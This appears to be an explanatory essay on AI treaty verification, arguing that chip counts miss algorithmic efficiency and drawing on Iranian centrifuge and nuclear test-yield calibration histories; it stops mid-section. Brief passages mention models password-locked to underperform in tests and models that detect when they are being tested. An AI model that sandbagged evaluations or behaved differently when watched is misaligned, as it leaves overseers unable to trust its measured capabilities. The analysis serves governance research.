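# Chip-counting AI treaties and the training efficiency they cannot observe

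## What a chip count measures and what it leaves out

To train an AI model, computers run an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Developers do this on AI accelerators, specialised chips that only a few companies can manufacture. Several research groups fear catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control, and have proposed international treaties to limit the training of the most powerful models. Most of these proposals work by controlling the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that set a hard cap on training. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the strictest proposal allows a thousandth as much computation as the loosest.

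Chips are a practical starting point. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe data, algorithms and computing hardware as three inputs to AI. They judge hardware the easiest to control because it is a physical asset. An algorithm is code or an idea in an engineer's head, so a state can hide it without building anything.

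Treaty partners who count chips learn roughly how much computation a state can do, but not how much capability it gets from that computation.

### How inspectors would count

A chip count starts with each state declaring where its AI data centres are, how many accelerators of each type they hold and who owns them. The state updates this registry when chips change hands. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe such a registry as feasible within a year. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed. About 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a campus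 in Indiana equal 470,000 H100e under the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Supply-chain records provide an independent total for checking declared chip counts. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those bottlenecks could track every new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. Records for chips already in circulation are incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but its catalogue of large facilities accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners and would leave about a million chips unaccounted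 for. Sales records show the type, quantity and buyer of chips, but not whether anyone has plugged them in.

Inspectors at a declared data centre would check a random sample of the declared chips, then install cameras and perimeter controls to keep the chips from being moved. To find undeclared sites, states can use satellite images and electricity records. A cluster of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A cluster of 1,000 H100e needs cooling equipment similar to a supermarket's, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them. A state that tries to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

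Location checks would replace some of the visits. Servers at known places send the chip a signal, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The weakness is that a state holding the chip might extract the key and let another machine answer from the approved location, which is why Scher and Thiergart put secure versions at least two years away.

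Without access to the buildings, even a simple count of chips is very uncertain. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025 to estimate that the company had 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on the company's cloud bills gave 1.64 million. Inspectors inside the buildings would count declared chips much more accurately, so access can fix this part of the problem.

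### From chips to capability

Two short formulas connect a chip count to what a state can build:

**training compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time**

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Rated speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a training run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, relative to a stated reference method. An efficiency of 3 means the developer needs a third as much compute as the reference method to reach the same capability.

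Inspectors can count the chips, look up their rated speed and learn the running time from logs or the electricity meter. Utilisation is harder to determine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists as an open research problem how to estimate the best utilisation a given workload can achieve on a given cluster, and how that should show up in power draw. Chips also often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a job performs more arithmetic than it strictly needs, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could use the difference for illicit work. The error from misjudging utilisation is bounded because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, but algorithmic efficiency has no such ceiling.

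Suppose states A and B each declare 100,000 H100s, and inspectors confirm every one. Each state trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rates 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion operations per second, or 989 trillion each. The training compute is then

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

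in both states. Now let A's methods be the reference, with an efficiency of 1, and let B's methods have an efficiency of 3. A's effective compute is 3.1 × 10²⁶ and B's is 9.2 × 10²⁶.

An inspector who walks through both sites finds the same racks, the same load of roughly 100 megawatts and the same 90-day job. Yet to build B's model, A would need 300,000 chips, or 270 days on its own 100,000. B could also match A's model in 30 days and have the chips free for the other 60. Both runs are legal under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but B's legal maximum is worth 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by A's methods. Overlooking a quarter of B's chips would cause a much smaller error in estimating B's capability than counting every chip and assuming B used A's methods.

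### What efficiency consists of

The single number in the formula stands for several quite different things in a laboratory. They differ in how much an outsider could notice.

| Part of efficiency | What it is | Trace in hardware, power or network traffic | Trace in a log that includes code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and optimiser | The layout of the model's calculations, and the rule that updates its weights | Weak; the pattern of traffic and power may shift | Clear, if reviewers recognise the method |
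| Training data | What the model reads, in what mix and order | Practically none | The data are there, but their quality is hard to judge |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the chip spends on each number | The strongest of the five; the chip must support the format | Clear |
| Post-training | Later training that turns a raw model into a useful one | Extra jobs, which may resemble ordinary use | The size is clear, the quality of the tasks much less so |
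| Distillation | Training on the outputs of a stronger model | Practically none at the site where training happens | Possible, if reviewers can recognise machine-written text |

The last column assumes a detailed log. A log that lists only how many chips ran for how many hours repeats what inspectors already know about chips and time, and adds no information about efficiency.

A gain from lower numerical precision can be counted as either chip speed or algorithmic efficiency. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who learns to train well in 8 bits nearly doubles the arithmetic from the same chip. An inspector who rates chips at 16 bits will count that gain as algorithmic efficiency, and one who uses the 8-bit rating will count it as speed. Either method works if the gain is counted only once. The draft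 treaty also gives its limit in a unit that multiplies speed by the number of bits. A chip's rating in that unit is almost the same for both formats, so it does not reflect the gain from switching to 8 bits.

Power meters and network sensors are very unlikely to show whether one optimiser is one and a half times as efficient as another, because they cannot reliably distinguish training from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart looked at whether readings of power draw, bandwidth and numerical precision could separate the two, and found many such methods easy to fool. For instance, a state could make its training 20% slower so that it looks like inference.

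Improvements in data are even harder to observe. Training on a trillion carefully filtered words takes as much computation as training on a trillion carelessly chosen ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects data improvements to be difficult to detect even for inspectors who are allowed to examine the training set. Techniques for confirming that a given dataset was used to train a given model need more research, and someone would still have to decide whether the dataset counts as an improvement. Scanning it for AI-written text would catch crude distillation, but it would also flag a good deal of harmless synthetic data. The owner of the stronger model probably has better evidence of distillation, since it may have records of the queries, but that owner may well be a company in another country.

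Post-training uses compute that inspectors can count. MIRI's draft is the only proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that sets a separate hard limit on post-training compute. The limit is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the draft's cap on the whole run. But reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, uses much of its compute to generate the attempts, and this looks like ordinary inference on a power meter. Two states could also use the same 10²³ FLOP to train on very different sets of tasks.

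The research behind these gains doesn't need much hardware either. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, openly released models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half of the innovations took less than 8 H100e to develop. The lowest monitoring threshold in any of the proposals is 16 H100e, in MIRI's draft, so a laboratory could have developed about half of these methods, one at a time, on clusters too small for even that treaty to cover. However, Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with the size of the run. A state that wants to be sure of its methods therefore needs bigger and more visible experiments. This also means that "three times as efficient" is shorthand, since the factor may be 3 for one size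 of model and different for another.

### A gap between states and a rate over time

The threefold gap between A and B compares two states on one date. Most of the literature instead discusses the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold a year. If that estimate were right, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later, and B's advantage in the example would amount to a one-year lead.

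Methods can improve very fast without opening a gap if everybody publishes, and one secret discovery can open a large gap even in a slow field. If negotiators know the rate of improvement, they can write a schedule into the treaty that lowers the cap every year, but a schedule does nothing about a gap. If the cap drops from 10²⁷ to a third of that, B's legal maximum falls to 10²⁷ in A's terms while A's own falls to 3.3 × 10²⁶, which leaves the ratio between them at 3.

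Harack and colleagues call a related gap, between secret methods and openly available ones, an "algorithmic overhang". They suggest, among other things, that third parties deliberately improve open methods to shrink the overhang. They acknowledge the drawback that everyone else would get the better methods too.

### Why states resist showing their methods

The direct way to learn a state's efficiency is to look at how it trains. Under the most developed proposal, the state declares a training run in enough detail for someone else to repeat part of it. Inspectors then rerun that part, which requires the code, in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was true, and the inspectors can also check the architecture and much else.

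Baker and colleagues explain why declaring how chips are used is a much larger step than registering who owns them. A list of the chips a company owns is of limited use to a competitor. A rival might use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration of how the company uses those chips includes its model weights and algorithms, which are its core assets.

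Harack and colleagues treat this as an example of a general conflict between transparency and security, in which the information that would prove a state's compliance may also make that state less safe. They say the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspection reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the other side's spies already know. The conflict has undermined verification before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about the regime's security apparatus to attack it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspections would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

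Training methods are close to the hardest case for inspection. The Oxford report suggests that algorithm code may be the most sensitive item in the declaration, since it contains the state's discoveries. But inspectors have good reason to want it, because a state could train a model using an undisclosed efficiency improvement and write code that makes the model perform poorly without a password, so that it looks unremarkable in tests.

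Automated checks that return only a yes or a no reduce the conflict but do not remove it. If the inspecting side submits a program that tests whether the code contains a certain technique, it learns something about the other side's methods from the answer, and enough such tests would let it map them. So the inspected state will want to read each test first and refuse the ones that reveal too much. But a state that has read the test can write code that passes it. Harack and colleagues expect "a kind of dance" between the two sides and say it is unclear where it would end.

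The Oxford report lists several ways to begin. States could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of their code and publish the code itself some years later, or sooner if they want to use it for a very large run. Or a neutral facility could run the secret algorithm on small, known datasets and estimate how its performance grows with compute. This second idea comes nearest to measuring efficiency directly, but it has three problems. The result is itself sensitive, because a rival could use it to learn how far ahead or behind it is. If the benefit of important methods depends on scale, as the work Scher cites found, small tests may miss them. And the facility can only test the code it receives. The report points out elsewhere that a state can easily prove it has a capability but can hardly prove it lacks one. The same is true of methods, so B could run all its declared training with last year's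 algorithm and keep the better one until it leaves the treaty.

### How the surveys treat algorithmic progress

Of the three large surveys of AI verification, Scher and Thiergart's came out in November 2024 and the other two in July 2025. All three give serious attention to algorithmic progress, mostly as the rate at which the compute needed for a violation falls for everyone, but they reach rather different conclusions.

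Scher and Thiergart count rising training efficiency among the core difficulties. Monitoring therefore has to cover a large amount of hardware from the start or expand over time, and they note that automated AI research could speed up these gains. They think the problem is eased somewhat because more compute still produces more capability. Whoever has the most chips will probably keep the most capable models, so a treaty covering only the current leading models could concentrate on the largest owners. This holds if efficiency gains are broadly available, but they are not when one developer has a secret threefold advantage.

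Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in the Oxford report. They make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training runs spread over many small data centres, but still conclude that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Their conclusion is about whether a known computation followed the rules. A regime could verify every run perfectly and still misjudge how much capability the permitted runs yield.

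Baker and colleagues think that preventing violations indefinitely is probably not viable if a treaty defines them by a fixed amount of compute or a fixed capability. Verification would instead give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States that need more time could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps the most compute-intensive experiments on algorithms. Barnett's finding suggests that restricting those experiments would leave many innovations unaffected.

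In a 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the necessary compute shrinks, the search for hidden sites fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Scher, also writing in 2026, argues that algorithms and data keep improving under limits on chips alone, so a durable halt has to restrict research as well. Scher also proposes testing finished models. If a treaty has frozen both chips and research, a model that scores higher than its predecessors is evidence of progress somewhere. The check fails if the state keeps the model secret. Even if the state hands the model over, the check is weak, because researchers cannot yet predict well what capability a given set of inputs should produce, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Scher would treat a surprising score as grounds for further investigation, not as proof.

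## Two nuclear agreements in which counting was not enough

Nuclear arms control has faced this kind of problem at least twice. Inspectors in Iran could count uranium centrifuges but had to infer each machine's output, and American seismologists could detect every large Soviet nuclear test but had to infer its explosive power. Both estimates depended on a conversion factor that nobody could observe directly, much as effective compute depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. Experts got both factors badly wrong for years, until physical measurements corrected them.

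### Iran's centrifuges

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and weapon-grade uranium is usually about 90% U-235. A centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas, which separates the heavier U-238 from the U-235. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on both the amount of uranium and the degree of enrichment. *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015) puts the work of enriching natural uranium for one bomb at 5,000 SWU. Heinonen was a former deputy director-general for safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

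According to *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, "breakout time" came out of the negotiations over Iran's programme, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. For an AI agreement, the equivalent is the time a state would need, after deciding to break the agreement, to reach a prohibited capability. In Iran's case the sum is short:

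**breakout time = separative work for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × output per centrifuge)**

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. The United States wanted a breakout time of at least a year, so that it would have time to detect a violation and respond. Whether a limit of 5,060 centrifuges met that target depended on how fast each one could enrich uranium.

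| Output per machine (SWU a year) | Output of 5,060 machines (SWU a year) | Time to reach 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3,542 | 16.9 months |
| 0.9 | 4,554 | 13.2 months |
| 1.2 | 6,072 | 9.9 months |

Two inspectors who counted the same number of machines could therefore differ by seven months in their estimates of the breakout time. A negotiator who wanted a breakout time of one year could allow 7,100 machines at the lowest output per machine, but only 4,200 at the highest.

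The figures in use in 2015 covered this whole range. The United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU and Iran 0.66. Heinonen and Henderson cited a remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. Salehi was presumably counting by the weight of the gas, about two thirds of which is uranium, so his remark implies at most about 1.3 SWU in the usual unit. Heinonen and Henderson concluded that the real breakout time might be seven or eight months. The formula above gives nine months at 1.3 SWU, so their estimate probably also includes the head start Iran would get from the 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium it could keep.

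*Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin 2015) also estimated 12 months, but it assumed an output of 0.79 SWU and a smaller bomb that needed only 4,000 SWU. Estimates could therefore agree on "one year" while differing on both inputs.

### How analysts worked out the real output

IAEA inspectors did not collect data on the output of Iran's centrifuges. The agency accepts that figure as proprietary information, as Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists explained in Nuclear Engineering International. AI companies regard their training methods the same way. But inspectors had to make sure that no uranium went missing, so they recorded how much gas entered and left the plant, how enriched it was, and how many machines were running.

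These records were enough to calculate the output. Apart from a little that stays in the equipment, all the uranium that enters a plant leaves as product or waste, and so does the U-235 in it. If 12 kilograms of natural uranium go in for each kilogram of 3.5% product, the waste must contain about 0.46% U-235. *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009) calculated this figure for Iran's main plant at Natanz.

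The calculation uses a standard function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of U-235. Separative work is the mass of the product times its V, plus the same for the waste, minus the same for the feed. With these numbers, it comes to about 3.3 SWU per kilogram of product. Multiplying that by the plant's production and dividing by the number of machines and the time gives the output per machine. Barzashka and Oelrich got 0.44 SWU a year per machine from November 2008 to October 2009.

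Earlier estimates of 1.4 to 3 SWU had been three to seven times too high. Joshua Pollack collected 33 published estimates in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010). The first, from March 2003, was 7 to 15 SWU. Inspectors had just seen the machines and probably had more modern ones in mind. The estimates fell in bursts as new information arrived, first about the design's origins, then from an Iranian official's 2006 television interview, and finally from the IAEA's reports on Natanz.

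David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) disputed the calculation in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, arguing that the published data were too incomplete for it. They also suspected that many of the machines in the IAEA's count were idle or broken, which would mean the working ones performed better than the average suggested. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that half or more would have to be idle for this to matter. They also objected to ISIS's use of Iranian logbooks. For the autumn of 2009, the logbooks implied that output per machine had doubled to 1.0 SWU, while the inspectors' calibrated measurements implied a rise from 0.43 to 0.49. By February 2010 ISIS had settled on 0.5 to 1.0 SWU, and Pollack declared a rough truce in Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010).

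Albright and Walrond (2011) calculated in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that output per centrifuge peaked at about 0.92 SWU in the winter of 2010 and fell to 0.74 by August 2011. Iran needed 5,860 machines in 2011 to make what 4,820 would have made a year earlier. One possible reason is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. If it mainly hit a newer group of machines that worked badly, the average output of the remaining machines would have risen as the count fell, then dropped again once Iran repaired the damage.

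Measured output also shows only what Iran chose to produce. A state could run its machines slowly for the inspectors and speed them up later. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* considered this unlikely, because Iran wanted a large stock of enriched uranium and running the machines slowly would have reduced production. Physics also limited how much each machine could produce. One estimate in Pollack's list, from validated American computer models, puts the maximum for the IR-1's Pakistani parent design at 2.1 to 2.2 SWU. Even at 2.2 SWU, 5,060 machines would need more than five months.

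More efficient centrifuges were a bigger risk. Using IAEA data from May 2025, Rob Goldston calculated that a group of 175 IR-6 centrifuges had a capacity of 912 SWU a year, or about 5.2 each. At that rate, a hall of 5,060 IR-6s would produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in about 2.3 months. To prevent this, the 2015 deal allowed only IR-1s to produce enriched uranium for ten years. Heinonen and Henderson also wanted to limit total capacity to 5,000 SWU a year, because a cap on the number of machines relies on an assumption about how much each one can produce.

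### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismic stations around the world easily detect explosions of this size, so counting the tests was easy, but there was a dispute about their yield.

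Seismologists measured the first waves to arrive at many stations, averaged them into a magnitude and converted the magnitude into a yield:

**magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site**

They had obtained A and B from American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains in its executive summary why the Soviet site in Kazakhstan needed a correction. The deep rock under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. Because magnitude is logarithmic, a wrong correction multiplies every estimated yield by the same factor.

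The United States could not sample that rock or set off a bomb of known size in it, but it had known since the 1960s how large the error might be. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes a 1965 American test in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced yield of 80.

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations.

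From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some accusers claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, while the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. Critics of the treaty distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents it as a device the Carter administration used to make tests of around 300 kilotons count as legal. The correction was easy to attack because nobody had measured it on site.

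The evidence for cheating was nevertheless weak. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, and the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error produces such results when a country tests right up to a threshold. The office's *Executive Summary* says statistical studies found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

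### The joint experiment of 1988

As a remedy, the treaty required both sides, once they had ratified it, to exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have let seismologists calculate the correction. The Senate held back from ratifying partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields, so the data that might have settled the question did not arrive until June 1988. Many experts doubted the value of an exchange anyway, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

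The Reagan administration preferred to measure each explosion on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. The claimed accuracy was a factor of 1.3, which for a 150-kiloton test means roughly 115 to 195 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX because it was useless for finding secret tests. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, gave this argument some support when he wrote in 1988 that some in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

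CORRTEX was useful for calibration, however. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country held a nuclear test with the other's scientists present. Measuring the yield with a cable near the bomb and the magnitude at distant stations gives the correction for that site. CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet instruments had measured 140, the planned yield. Given the method's margin of error, the CORRTEX reading was compatible with a legal test.

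The US government did not release the yield of the Soviet test, but in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions. A station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent explosions, and their published yields were all within a factor of 1.3 of the yields estimated from the seismic signal. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations and wrote that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

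### What could calibrate AI training

AI's closest equivalent to Iran's uranium accounts is the compute used in a training run and the capability of the resulting model. Inspectors who knew the compute and could test the model could estimate the training efficiency. The Iranian calculation worked so well because uranium is conserved, so analysts could calculate the waste without sampling it. Capability follows no such conservation law, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the work needed to produce a prohibited model.

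Two states could run a joint experiment in which each trains a model on the same number of chips for the same time and a neutral party tests both. Alternatively, laboratories could disclose their loss curves, which show how a model's prediction errors fall as it trains.

Incentives would be a problem in either case. The Soviet Union had good reason to want an accurate correction, since it would clear the country of cheating. A state with unusually efficient training methods would want the test to underestimate them, because a high result might reduce its chip allowance, and it could use last year's methods in the test. Iran would have produced less enriched uranium if it had run its centrifuges slowly. A company that sells its models also loses something if it leaves its best methods out of them, which is some reason to trust estimates from commercial models, but a covert project with no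 customers loses nothing by hiding its methods.

Hidden efficiency is also more useful to a cheater than measurement error was. In the 1980s, US officials described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two and suggested that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But the error was partly random. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering at 150 or below, and an equal chance of registering above 600. No planner could rely on a low reading, especially over several tests. A state with a secret threefold gain in efficiency benefits from it in every training run and knows roughly how large it is.

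Calibrations also go out of date faster for AI training than they did in either nuclear case. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so a good calibration in 1988 could correct estimates going back to 1976. The IR-1's output roughly doubled and then declined within a few years, but analysts could follow it because inspectors kept reporting. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart use, a calibration is off by a factor of 1.3 after about three months and by a factor of 2 in less than eight.

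The comparison is weakest when it comes to copying. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* calls knowledge of centrifuges irreversible and transferable, but a state that learns how to build a centrifuge five times as good still has to build thousands of them. In 2011, according to Albright and Walrond, sanctions had left Iran short of the special steel it needed even for IR-1s. Inspectors also have time to notice new machines arriving in a hall. A better training algorithm is a file that a state can install on every chip it already owns without changing anything an inspector counts.

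### Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable

Even a good calibration leaves some error, and governments have to decide whether to accept it. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in *War on the Rocks*, Daley (2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

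The later treaty supports Daley's argument. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor-of-two uncertainty adequate, because repeated Soviet tests above the limit would be detected and a single one would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration cited the same factor of two as a reason not to ratify. Seismology had improved by then, and most seismologists thought newer methods could already reduce the factor to about 1.5. The administrations accepted different amounts of error because they wanted different things from a treaty.

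Daley expects the same fight over AI and imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. As algorithms improve, someone would have to decide when the threshold for declaring a run is out of date. Opponents could treat every possible efficiency gain as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. Inspectors would need more access to satisfy these opponents, but the inspected state, fearing espionage, would respond by allowing less.

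Daley proposes that governments, laboratories and outside scientists begin joint tests before negotiating positions harden, and that they publish their uncertainty ranges even where the methods have to stay secret. The Group of Scientific Experts set a nuclear precedent, spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for a complete test ban. AI would need much shorter cycles, and Daley suggests starting with unofficial exercises, which also have a nuclear precedent. In 1986, two years before the official joint experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Under the same agreement, Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of known size near the site to help calibrate it.

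## Estimating efficiency from public benchmarks

Seismologists could correct their formula once they had explosions of known size. The closest equivalent outsiders have for AI training is the public record of several hundred released models, with test scores and at least a rough estimate of the training compute for each. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have used it to estimate how fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability.

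Published estimates of training efficiency gains run from about 3 to 60 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes the whole range, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, from a single 2024 study. After two years, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 if efficiency improved 3 times a year, and about 28 if it improved 60 times a year.

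### The first estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English. The prediction error, or loss, falls in a regular way as models grow:

**loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. To account for progress, they let each weight and each word of text count for more every year, as if a model with newer methods were larger than it is. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two yearly gains combine into one gain for compute.

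Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes gains from post-training. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they saw no gain that large in their data.

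Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also objects to the fit's assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If the laboratories with the best methods also tend to run the largest (or the smallest) training jobs, the fit will attribute some progress to the wrong cause. Whitfill found that one constant, which describes how much extra data helps, was about nine times larger in controlled experiments than in the fit. A first-pass correction would make estimated progress nine times slower, reducing a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. Whitfill warns that the studies could differ for other reasons and that the bias could run the other way.

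The assumption is a bigger problem for a treaty than its effect on the average suggests, because it sets the efficiency gap between states A and B to zero before the calculation begins.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what recent models can do, so later studies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Each benchmark can only compare models within a limited range of ability, so neither FrontierMath nor WinoGrande can measure the gap between GPT-2, from 2019, and a recent model. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems, and the recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

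Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together:

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, the formula gives predicted scores of 17%, 59% and 93%.

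The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and each model had scores on at least four. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Capability and difficulty affect a score only through the difference between them, so the researchers fixed the zero point by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0. They also set its slope to 1. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that have scores on benchmarks from both sets.

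This step uses no dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

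A single overall score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A state could likewise build a model with a middling overall score that is very good at something a treaty prohibits.

### From capability to compute

The next step connects capability to training compute:

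**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The constant k describes how much capability increases with extra compute, and b describes the quality of a developer's methods. A developer with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

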